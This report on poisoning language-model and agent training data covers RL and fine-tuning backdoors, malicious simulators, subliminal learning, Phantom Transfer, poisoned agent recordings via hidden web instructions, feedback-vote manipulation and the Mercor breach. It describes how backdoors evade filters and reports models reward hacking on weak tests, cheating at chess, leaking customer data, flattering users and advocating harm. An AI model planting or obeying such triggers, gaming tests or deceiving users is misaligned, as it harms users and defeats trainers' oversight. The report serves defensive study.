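The poisoned models were about as good at mathematics, science and programming as the clean ones. Across the three subjects, the average rate of harmful answers rose from 14% to 69%. This rise of 55 percentage points is hard to reconcile with the 73% in the paper's abstract.

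As in pretraining, the attack worked about equally well on training sets of different sizes as long as the number of poisoned examples stayed the same.

Supervised fine-tuning needed only about 50 poisoned examples to reach a similar success rate, but it made the model less safe even without the trigger. Two backdoor defences cut the fine-tuned backdoor's success rate from 79% to 29% and 24%, but reduced the reinforcement learning backdoor's rate only from 69% to 57% and 61%. The reinforcement learning backdoor also carried over much better to kinds of harm that the poisoned tasks had not covered, succeeding on 82% of those tests compared with 39% for the fine-tuned one. Similarly, Rando and Tramèr found that fine-tuning on their poisoned data without reinforcement learning did not produce a backdoor that worked on new prompts.

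Several things make this attack less alarming. The trigger is a long set of instructions, which Guo and colleagues admit makes it easier to detect than a single word. The poisoned tasks also contain harmful requests, which don't belong in a mathematics dataset, so a simple content filter would probably catch many of them. And these models resist harmful requests so weakly that an attacker hardly needs a backdoor. On one benchmark, the backdoored Qwen2.5-7B complied with 59% of harmful requests, while an existing way of rephrasing requests achieved 76% compliance from the same model without any poisoning. The attack would be more useful against a model that resists such rephrasing, but Guo and colleagues tested no model with more than 14 billion weights.

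### Simulators, supplied agents and honest mistakes

The developer of a simulator can influence training without seeing the rewards. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Daze, in which the simulator only receives the agent's actions and returns what happens next, while the trainer's own code calculates the reward. The simulator occasionally shows the agent a trigger. If the agent responds with the action the attacker wants, training continues normally. If it does anything else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for a while, which reduces its reward. The agent therefore learns to respond to the trigger with the attacker's action, because this keeps it in control of its later actions.

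In three simulated robot tasks, with the trigger present in 1% of steps, agents took the attacker's action in 92% to 99% of tests and otherwise performed about as well as clean agents. In four Atari games, the rate was at least 97.6%. The backdoor also worked on physical robots. One drove into another at an intersection instead of waiting, and one carrying a ball to a table turned sharply and dropped it.

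Trainers who download ready-made agents to train their own system against take a similar risk. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a paper on the website of the machine learning conference ICML, describes a supplied agent that plants a backdoor in the system just by playing with it. With 3% of the training data corrupted, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time at its peak and cut the system's performance by 80%.

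These numbers are not estimates for language models. Rathbun and colleagues trained controllers that choose a few numbers or one move from a short list at each step, while a language model writes long text and has already had a great deal of training. But the same idea could apply to language models. If a simulated office application became unreliable unless an agent used a particular supplier's product, the agent would learn to prefer that product. An engineer who noticed the unreliability would probably assume the software had a bug.

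Real bugs cause a related problem. Suppose a task asks for a program that sorts any list, but the tests use the same three lists every time. A program that recognises those lists and prints stored answers will pass. Reinforcement learning can pick up this trick very quickly, as the arithmetic of the method that Guo and colleagues used shows. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt gets a training signal of

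*A* = (*r* − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*),

where *r* is its reward. If one attempt in eight uses the trick and earns 1 while the honest attempts fail and earn 0, the trick gets a signal of +2.65 and each honest attempt gets −0.38. When half the attempts use it, the signal is still +1. It reaches zero only when all eight do, because there is then no difference left to learn from. So a rare trick that works gets the strongest push, and it gets it on exactly the tasks that the model cannot yet do properly.

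The model may then look for similar gaps in other tasks. This can happen without anyone intending it. The trainer often can't tell whether the vendor left the gap on purpose, but can fix the test either way.

### The Mercor breach

The best-documented attack on a human data vendor was a theft from Mercor. In late March 2026, a hacking group known as TeamPCP inserted malware into LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library that connects applications to AI services. The malware collected passwords and access keys from the machines that ran it, including Mercor's. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) dates the release of the malicious versions to 27 March, but a complaint against Mercor dates the intrusion to about 24 March.

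Mercor confirmed the incident within days, saying it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) notes that Mercor was the first organisation to publicly acknowledge being hit by the campaign. On 25 June, Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) told its experts that the company had finished its investigation and that the incident had affected their personal information, and offered them free credit monitoring. A notice on its website also mentioned the personal data of clients and customers, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*.

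Most of the more dramatic details come from the hackers or from people suing Mercor. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the gang published samples that seemed to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems, and that Mercor did not answer questions about the gang's claims. The allegedly stolen data consisted of 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. The figure of more than 40,000 affected people comes from a lawsuit.

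The most important question for the laboratories was whether the thieves had also taken their training methods. A vendor's instructions reveal what a laboratory wants its next model to do well and how it judges a good answer. A competitor could learn more from these instructions than from the finished examples. Reports in April said customers' datasets and details of secret projects might have leaked, but Nolan described those reports as unconfirmed. Mercor's notice to its experts concerns their personal information.

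Meta paused its work with Mercor and began an investigation, a spokesman confirmed (Bindley, 2026, *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup*). OpenAI said it was investigating but did not pause its projects, according to The Next Web. Anthropic declined to comment. By late April, workers had filed at least seven class actions. Mercor strongly disputed their claims, which it called speculative.

The breach did not slow Mercor's growth for long. Judging by *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026), in July the company seemed to have lost Meta for good, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still customers. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation before the attack. Perhaps the laboratories that stayed decided the damage was small, or could not easily replace Mercor. Either way, the risk of losing customers may not be enough to make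 vendors spend heavily on security.

These accounts contain no claim that the intruders altered training data. But stolen passwords that let someone copy a dataset may also let them edit it, and an edit would be harder to notice than an extortion demand. A customer that hears about a breach like this should ask which data the intruder could change, as well as which data they could read.

### Controls and what they catch

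A customer can ask several people to do the same task. If the hospital firm gave each of its 40,000 notes to three randomly chosen labellers and kept the majority answer, one hostile labeller could never outvote the other two. Two working together would control the answer only on notes assigned to both of them, about 98 in total, compared with 1,600 if each note had one labeller. Using three labellers triples the cost of labelling, and it works less well for ratings, because honest people often disagree about which answer is better.

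Rando and Tramèr suggest a cheaper way to protect ratings: one person writes the prompt and another ranks the answers. The second person doesn't know that the secret word means anything and will normally choose the safe answer. Rando and Tramèr's own attack would then fail unless the two people worked together or the attacker could choose who did the ranking.

Hidden test items, for which the customer already knows the right answer, are a good way to find careless workers. If 40 of a labeller's 800 notes are tests and the labeller gets 5% of notes wrong at random, there is an 87% chance of at least one failure. Tests are much less effective against someone who misbehaves only on prompts with a secret word, because nobody else knows to include that word in a test. The firm could take its hidden items from the notes that clinicians label independently, as long as the vendor can't tell its workers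 which ones they are.

Limits on how much one person can contribute force an attacker to recruit accomplices. If nobody could supply more than 0.2% of the comparisons, an attacker would need 25 people to reach 5%. Limits are less useful where 50 or 200 examples are enough for an attack, since few projects could restrict every expert to so few. They also fail if one person has several accounts, which only the vendor can detect. For the hospital firm, a strict limit would also expose patients' notes to more labellers.

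Vetting workers more thoroughly also means holding more personal data that could be stolen. *Mercor Data Breach*, published by Hausfeld, one of the law firms suing Mercor, alleges that the company held recorded interviews, facial data, background checks, bank details and screenshots from monitoring software on workers' own computers. A vendor would collect much of this to check that its experts are real and do their own work. It should delete the data once it has served that purpose, so that it can't be stolen in a later breach.

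For environments, Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the trainer can read, either open-source or built in-house. They concede that code review can miss a malicious change, which may look like domain randomisation, the deliberate variation that many simulators add to make agents more robust. Before any model trains in an environment, trainers should also run simple programs in it, including one that does nothing, one that acts at random and one that tries to cheat. If any of them earns a high reward, the scoring is broken. During training, engineers should read the highest-scoring attempts at hard tasks, since these are the most likely to involve cheating.

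Trainers should sandbox outside environments, as they should outside datasets, and calculate rewards with their own code where possible. This protects the training machines and stops vendors from changing the rewards. It would not stop Daze, which does not alter the rewards, or poisoned tasks that a working checker scores correctly. To look for these attacks, a trainer could train small models with and without each vendor's material and compare their behavior on tasks from other sources. This comparison could still miss a hidden trigger.

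A contract can at least set how quickly the vendor must tell the customer about an attack. Mercor emailed its experts in early April and sent the results of its investigation almost three months after the intrusion. A laboratory that trains continuously could have used a lot of suspect data in that time. Its contract should require the vendor to give notice within days, list the files the intruder could have read or changed, name all subcontractors, preserve original work for comparison, and keep each client's projects separate.

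A firm can most reliably limit what a vendor can leak by giving it less data. The hospital firm could have labellers log in to a server that the firm controls, so that the vendor never holds a copy of the notes or the finished labels. An intruder with a labeller's password could still read and change whatever that labeller was working on, but not the other 39,200 notes.

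## Training data written by other models

A trainer who replaces hired workers with a language model no longer has to worry about dishonest labellers, but now has to trust whoever controls the model. One way model output enters training is distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a stronger teacher. The student may train on text that the teacher wrote, or learn to match the probability that the teacher gives each possible next token, which gives it much more information than the text alone.

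| Route | What the trainer gets | Who controls the upstream model |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Answers or next-token probabilities | The company that runs the teacher, or the trainer if the weights are public |
| Generated questions and answers | Examples on subjects the trainer picks | The same, though whoever writes the requests also shapes the result |
| Model-written reasoning | Worked solutions, often with only the final answer checked | The same as for distillation |
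| Model graders | Scores, or a choice between two answers | The grader's developer and whoever writes its instructions |
| AI text in a web crawl | Pages that look like any others | Nobody the trainer can identify |

A trainer who runs a downloaded model at least knows that its weights stay the same, but the provider of a paid service can change the model or its hidden instructions without telling customers. The hospital firm faces this risk because it uses such a service to generate its 10,000 examples of rare conditions.

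### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. The teacher receives a hidden instruction to love owls, then continues lists of random-looking numbers. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The student starts as a copy of the same base model as the teacher and trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction. Afterwards, it often names the owl as its favourite animal.

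Feng and colleagues repeated this using a teacher that favoured cats, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, and 25,800 lists of numbers. They asked each student 50 versions of the question about its favourite animal, 20 times each. A student trained with only a very small adapter answered "cat" 87% of the time, while one trained by updating all its weights did so 3% of the time. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had concluded from similar results that the effect depends on adapters. But Feng and colleagues also got strong transfer from full fine-tuning when they used 500,000 lists.

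Training on numbers might change a model's preferences even if the teacher had none. To rule this out, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) trained control students on numbers from the original model. Like the other students, the controls became worse at ordinary text, but they did not acquire the preference.

Researchers still disagree about which property of the numbers carries the trait. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often the teacher used each number. This kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal. A trainer who checks number frequencies might therefore catch some cases and miss others.

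### Why unrelated data can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start with the same weights, *θ*₀. The case of squared error shows the idea. Suppose the teacher takes a small step in its weights, Δ_T, directly downhill on its training objective *L*_T. The student then takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs on any set of inputs.

Let *J* describe how the outputs on those inputs change as each weight changes. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about *J*Δ_T, so the student's step is

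Δ_S = *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ_T,

where *η* is the learning rate. The product of the two steps shows whether they point the same way:

Δ_T · Δ_S = *η*|*J*Δ_T|² ≥ 0.

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. Because the teacher took a gradient descent step on *L*_T, the student's step cannot raise *L*_T, as long as both steps are small. The inputs affect only *J*, so they don't have to be about owls. If the teacher's change doesn't affect its outputs on those inputs, *J*Δ_T is zero and the student doesn't move.

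The theorem covers only one training step and doesn't specify how far the student moves. Real training takes thousands of steps, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee may fail once the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested subliminal learning over a full training run. The teacher and student were small networks with the same starting weights. Each had ten outputs for the handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to read digits, while the student saw only random noise and learned to match the teacher's three spare outputs. The student then read real digits with an average accuracy of 55% over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

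On 78% of training steps, imitating the spare outputs also pushed the student slightly towards reading digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. A trainer could not normally use this defence, because it requires knowing the trait in advance. A more practical method, which penalises early departures from the original model, reduced accuracy only to 49%.

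### When teacher and student differ

The theorem requires the teacher and student to share starting weights, and transfer is usually much weaker when they don't. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues taught a Qwen model to count letters, then trained an NVIDIA Nemotron model on its answers to unrelated questions. The Nemotron model counted correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for a control. Nemotron reached 81% when trained directly on letter counting, so it was capable of learning the task.

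Tang and colleagues looked for weaker effects by training many pairs of small models with different settings. The table shows how often a student's preference for the target animal was stronger than every control's, and the typical increase in the animal's probability among those students.

| Pythia teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
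| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Some transfer also occurred between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures, so transfer does not require the shared starting weights that the theorem assumes. Most of these models had only 160 million weights, and the effects may differ in size in large models.

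### Skills, backdoors and cheating

The traits in the original study were simplistic, as Nature Asia notes in its summary. Dubiński and colleagues tested more complicated traits, using teachers and students that shared a base model. Students trained on number lists from a teacher that cheats at computer chess tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model and at most 7% for students of non-cheating teachers.

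Another teacher had a backdoor that made it answer in French when the prompt contained a woman's name. Its students, which also trained only on numbers, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none with a man's name.

Both results relied on the teacher's next-token probabilities. When a student trained on the numbers alone, the backdoor needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000 and peaked at 17%. A trainer who receives only text from a teacher is therefore probably less exposed than one who also uses its probabilities.

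In some distillation methods, the student writes the training text and the teacher supplies only probabilities. Tang and colleagues found that a teacher's preferences can also transfer to the student this way, and that a few hundred distinct texts produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000. Reading the training text would not help detect these preferences, because the teacher wrote none of it.

A grader can also pass on a bias without writing any of the training data. Feng and colleagues tested a method in which a model told to love owls selects pairs of answers from an existing collection, such as posts from Stack Exchange. It keeps the pairs where the instruction most increases its preference for the better answer. In some settings, student models trained on these pairs came to favour owls.

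### Poison that spreads through synthetic data

A poisoned model does not necessarily pass the poison on to models trained on its output. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) poisoned 2% of a Llama model's fine-tuning data, then had the model answer ordinary questions to create a synthetic dataset. Many existing attacks worked almost every time on the model itself, but the planted content appeared in at most 1.1% of its synthetic answers. This is because the questions used to build datasets are rarely about the attacker's chosen subject. In the collections the team checked, at most 0.24% were. Raising the poison rate would not help, because the attacker does not control the questions.

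The Virus Infection Attack gets around this by hiding the planted text inside answers to unrelated questions, so the model learns to insert it almost anywhere. The attack raised the share of synthetic answers containing planted content to between 22% and 67% for five existing types of backdoor.

One filter checks the teacher's training data for sudden changes in how predictable the text is. It found 87% of the poisoned examples when the attacker inserted the text at random. It found only 29% when the attacker chose the position carefully and used a language model to blend the text in, and it wrongly flagged about 14% of clean examples. The student's trainer has an easier task, because if 60% of the teacher's answers contain the same planted message, someone who reads five of them has a 99% chance of seeing it.

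Attackers have a similar difficulty with backdoors because a trainer's questions rarely contain the trigger. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that existing backdoors do not reliably survive distillation, but it describes one designed to survive it.

### Phantom Transfer and the filters that failed

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built an attack that is much harder to see and works across model families. They told Google's Gemma 3 to feel positive about a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer 52,000 ordinary requests briefly. They then removed answers that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, or in which a language model detected any favourable sentiment. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise.

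OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still acquired the preferences. The table shows how often it named the target when asked for its favourite country, leader or religion. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Target | 10% of data removed at random | Judge told about the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
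| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The judge was given the target, the method and the identity of the model that wrote the data, but it flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples. Filters based on word frequencies did no better, and four filters designed to detect unusual examples in a numerical representation of the text also failed. Even a classifier trained on real poisoned examples stopped only the Stalin attack. The attack also worked on OLMo, Llama and Qwen student models, though its strength varied.

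Draganov and colleagues show that eleven particular defences failed. This does not establish their broader claim that nobody can filter out the poison, even if they know exactly how it got there. An earlier post on the work, *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, concedes that the attack "isn't strictly subliminal" because the text keeps associations with the target. For example, the judge removed a list of party supplies that included "bin liners", which the paraphrasing model changed to "trash bags". Feng and colleagues cite later investigations in which people and language models could often identify the preference from such traces, so better filters may be possible.

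Most of the datasets were also entirely poisoned. When the team mixed in clean data, success depended on the poison rate, so clean data can dilute this attack. Using 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as using 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors with fixed triggers. The hospital firm's model-written examples make up 20% of its data, but repeating them five times would raise their share to 56%.

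### Problems that need no attacker

Model collapse is the gradual loss of rare facts and unusual phrasing when models train on the output of earlier models for several generations. It happens because each model reproduces common material more reliably than rare material. Collapse reduces variety and accuracy in general, whereas an attacker wants a particular behaviour and usually wants everything else to stay normal. Adding human-written data helps against collapse but would not reliably remove a backdoor.

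Students can inherit a teacher's ordinary quirks as well. Conmy's *Open distillation of hereditary traits* describes a way to study this, using Gemma 3's frequent expressions of negative emotion as an example. A reader commenting on *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* raised the possibility that AI text on the web has similar effects on models trained on it, and said the key question is the dose. The experiments here used far higher concentrations of one teacher's output than a web crawl would normally contain, so they can't answer that question.

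### Choosing a generator and testing the student

Using a generator unrelated to the student's base model is an easy precaution. It removes the shared starting weights that the theorem depends on, though it would not have stopped Phantom Transfer. A company that trains its next model on its last model's output, starting from the same weights, loses this protection.

Paraphrasing is less dependable. It weakened Phantom Transfer but usually left most of the effect. It also adds another supplier, since the paraphrasing model's output enters the training data.

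Recording which model wrote each example lets a trainer remove the affected examples if a generator later turns out to be compromised, though it doesn't prevent a compromise by itself. The record should include the model's version, the date, the settings and the full instructions. In the cat experiments and Phantom Transfer, the teacher's bias came entirely from an instruction, so an attacker who could edit the prompt would not need to change the weights.

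Testing the student can reveal effects that reading the data misses, but the results depend on the prompts used. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a standard opening instruction that named ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers with that instruction and 13% with no instruction, close to the original model's 9%. Testers should use the instructions from training as well as those planned for release. They should also ask everyday questions, because some of the students in Feng and colleagues' experiments gave an unrelated answer when asked about their favourite animal but put the teacher's favourite into their stories.

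In *Phantom Transfer*, direct questions raised suspicion about every model with an ordinary planted preference, but also in 30% of tests on a clean model. The questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that instead identifies the trait from the student's weights. It succeeded for nearly every student tested, but the traits were simple preferences for topics such as animals.

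The hospital firm could have an unrelated model answer the same 10,000 requests, train a second student on those answers, and have clinicians compare the two students on independently labelled notes. Both students should use the training settings planned for the final model, because the training method made a large difference in the cat experiments.

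## Fine-tuning data and user feedback

Trainers choose the supplier when they buy labels or ask another model for examples, but later training also uses data from people they did not choose. Customers upload examples to fine-tuning services, users rate a chatbot's answers, and developers train new AI agents on recordings of agents at work.

Fine-tuning datasets are small, so each example has more influence. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. One bad example in 50 is 2% of the data, though someone can easily read all 50 before training. Datasets of a few thousand examples are harder to protect because they take too long to read carefully, yet one contributor can still influence the model.

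### Poisoned instructions

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many kinds of task, each written as a request. Developers often assemble the examples from public collections. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested what an outsider could do by contributing to one of these collections. The attacker's goal was to make the model judge any text containing a certain name as positive. The team fine-tuned models on about 5,000 examples of sentiment and toxicity labelling, 100 of them poisoned. On 13 tasks not in the training data, a model with 3 billion weights mislabelled 92.8% of the negative texts that contained the name.

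Those 100 examples had wrong labels, which a reviewer might notice. A second version of the attack used correctly labelled examples, which were positive texts that repeated the name and that another model mistook for negative. The error rate was 55.6% with 100 of these examples and 77.6% with 400. Relabelling the data would not have stopped this version.

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) highlights the finding that larger models seemed easier to poison. That was true of the sentiment attack, but a second attack, meant to ruin the model's answers on any task, lowered accuracy more in the smallest model (36.9 points) than in the largest (25.0 points).

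The second attack also depended on poisoning many tasks. When the team put 756 poisoned examples into only two tasks, accuracy fell by 10.6 points, slightly more than the 8.1-point drop for a clean model. The same number of examples spread over 36 tasks lowered accuracy by at least 42.9 points. A developer who combines public datasets should therefore check whether one contributor appears in several of them.

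Wan and colleagues removed the examples that the model predicted least well. Discarding 6.3% of the data this way removed half the poisoned examples, and retraining on the rest cut the error rate to 35.2%. But with a model trained for six passes over the data instead of two, removing half the poisoned examples would have meant discarding 53.2% of the dataset, because by then the model had learned the poisoned examples too.

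### Three ways to corrupt an agent

Developers often train an agent on recordings of a stronger agent doing similar work. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025), a ServiceNow study, compared three places where an attacker could interfere. The attacker might supply some of the recordings, publish the base model, or control a web page or tool that the stronger agent uses during recording. In the last case, hidden instructions on the page make the stronger agent misbehave, and the developer unknowingly records the misbehaviour as an example to imitate.

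The team tested customer service agents for a simulated shop or airline, and agents that browse simulated websites. In each case, the attacker wanted the agent to send private information to an outside server when a trigger appeared.

| Entry point | Customer service: attack success | Web browsing: attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 97.1% with 100 poisoned examples | 99.1% with 454 |
| Page or tool used during recording | 100% with 200 | 91.7% with 1,242 |
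| Base model | Over 90% after clean fine-tuning | 100% after clean fine-tuning |

In the customer service results, 40 poisoned recordings had no effect and 80 produced a 1% success rate, but 100 were enough for an almost perfect attack. Pallakonda and colleagues needed at least 750 examples for their credential-stealing agent, so neither 100 nor 750 is a safe limit for other systems.

The page attack needs the least access. In its test, the trigger was the hidden instruction itself, which some agents obey without any poisoning. Before fine-tuning, this instruction already worked on the student agent 17% of the time in customer service and 41% in web browsing, so the poisoned recordings made an existing weakness much worse.

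Developers usually keep only recordings in which the agent completes its task. This does not remove poisoned recordings, because an agent can leak a customer's address and still process the order correctly. Reinforcement learning also failed to stop the attack, for the same reason. Three rounds on clean tasks raised the share of tasks completed from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack's success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. An attack that sent the agent to another website was easier to notice, since the agent then completed only 5% of its tasks.

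Boisvert, Puri and Drouin write in *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, the company's summary for general readers, that the backdoored agents improved at normal tasks, which might tempt developers to choose them. But they improved relative to models with no fine-tuning, and clean fine-tuning improved those models about as much. A developer would therefore have no particular reason to prefer the poisoned version.

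Four models designed to flag harmful content did poorly at screening the recordings. In the best result, one model caught 69.3% of the bad examples in the web recordings made with poisoned pages, with no false alarms. That would still have left about 380 bad examples, and 225 were enough to have some effect in the direct attack.

A simpler check would probably have caught these particular attacks. The developer could list every outside address that a recorded agent sent data to and investigate the unfamiliar ones. This would not help if the agent leaked data through an approved service such as email, a variation that Boisvert and colleagues also mention.

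### Learning from votes

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned language from the people who talked to it, began posting hateful messages less than a day after its launch in March 2016 (CNN, 2016). Users had also found that they could tell it to repeat their words.

Chatbot companies now collect users' votes on answers and later train on them. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) showed how one user might influence that training, even though the model writes the answers and thousands of other people vote too. The user asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then votes for the false one whenever it appears. The model must produce the false statement some of the time for the user to have anything to reward, but if it always does, it has little left to learn.

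The main training method in the study, KTO, adjusts the model to reduce

1 − *σ*(*fβ*(*r* − *z*)),

where *f* is +1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, and *r* is the logarithm of the answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. The term *z* measures how far the model has drifted in general, *β* sets the strength of the effect, and *σ* is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. An upvote therefore makes the answer more likely. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is true or why the model gave it.

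The team simulated 2,000 votes, 200 of them malicious, using a model with 7 billion weights. Before training, the model chose the false one of two statements about an invented animal 5% of the time. After training, it did so 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker had added the ordinary question to each request. With false financial news, 100 malicious votes among 10,000 honest ones produced a 73% success rate, compared with 34% for a model trained without any malicious votes.

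The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. In datasets of up to 5,000 votes, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news, even when 40% of the votes were malicious. With 5,000 malicious votes out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. The attack worked better on code, where 200 malicious votes led the model to write a particular insecure setting in 60% of its programs. The model had already learned that setting as a common shortcut, and it is probably easier to make a model favor something it has learned than to teach it a new fact.

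With DPO, another training method, the figure on the multiple-choice test was only 11%. This looks far weaker than the main result, though Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable. They also did not test any company's real feedback system, which might discard such odd conversations.

Honest votes can also cause trouble, even without an attacker, because people like praise. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said it had added a reward based on users' votes, and that its changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check.

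### When narrow training has broad effects

In the attacks described so far, the attacker chooses what the model will do wrong, but Betley and colleagues (2025) found that narrow training can also cause misbehaviour on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity.

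*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which Betley and colleagues used the same kind of code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad effect largely disappeared, so the code alone does not explain it. The model seems to learn something about the sort of assistant that would give such answers.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance produced the same effect. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal signals into features people can often interpret. The feature that best controlled the misbehaviour normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave,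 and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Similarly, the *Persona Subspace* paper reports that blocking a small set of such signals during fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

Domingues and colleagues still regard the cause as contested, because researchers have tested rival explanations on different models and data. Their comparison covered eight open models and 13 datasets. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result, the average effect ranged from 0.001 to 0.565 across models, with no clear relationship to model size. The most affected model had also become less capable, which may account for part of its score. The least affected model has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method may have modified little of it.

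Emergent misalignment also depends on the kind of text used. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models on human-written web pages about villains and domination did not reliably cause it, but fine-tuning them on synthetic questions and answers based on the same pages did. This makes emergent misalignment mainly a concern for fine-tuning.

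Causing misalignment also takes a lot of bad data. In mixtures of 6,000 examples, Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, and for code it took 75%. An outsider who slips in a hundred examples is unlikely to reach those proportions, but a careless labelling vendor might, and a customer who uploads the whole dataset can.

Researchers disagree about how easily the damage can be repaired. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated it with 35 training steps of four good examples each. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports very fast recovery at first, but attributes most of it to differences in answer length. Once the lengths matched, further training could make the models misaligned again. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues found that diluting the bad data or adding harmless training afterwards can hide the problem from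 general tests, but the model still misbehaves when a prompt resembles the original training data.

### When customers bring their own data

A company that sells fine-tuning trains on data it did not collect, for a purpose it may not know. The customer may be trying to remove the model's safety training, or may unknowingly supply poisoned data.

The provider's first job is to isolate customers from one another by giving each a separate copy of the weights or a separate adapter, so that one customer's bad data cannot affect another's model. This isolation ends if the provider later trains its general model on customers' uploads. The provider also needs to protect the datasets, which may contain trade secrets, and the fine-tuned weights, which may reveal some of them.

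Most providers check for harmful content. Microsoft screens the uploaded data, then tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI tests finished models in 13 categories, including hate, violence and self-harm, and blocks any model that fails too often. Neither insecure code nor deception has a category of its own. Uploaded data can also look harmless and still cause harm, as the insecure code did.

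*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) proposes an AI agent that examines the fine-tuning dataset, compares the model before and after training, and gives the fine-tuning job a risk score. This seems more promising than screening the data alone, because the agent can test the model for problems it suspects from the data. For the method in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the audit would also have to cover the customer's grader, which determines what the model is rewarded for.

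OpenAI is leaving the fine-tuning business. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access in May 2026, and active customers cannot start new jobs after 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until the company retires their base models. Firms that move to open models will have to do their own safety checks.

### Limits, delays, tests and rollback

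A provider can easily limit the number of votes it accepts from each account. If no account could supply more than five votes to a training run, the 200 votes in *LLM Hypnosis* would take 40 accounts. This is only a small obstacle where accounts are free, so a provider should also look for many votes on the same unusual claim. It could also ignore votes on any answer whose text the user had dictated, which would stop this attack with little effect on ordinary users.

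Holding feedback for a few weeks before using it gives staff time to find linked accounts and discard their votes, but the model would also take longer to learn from genuine complaints. The delay does little against someone who votes slowly from accounts that look normal.

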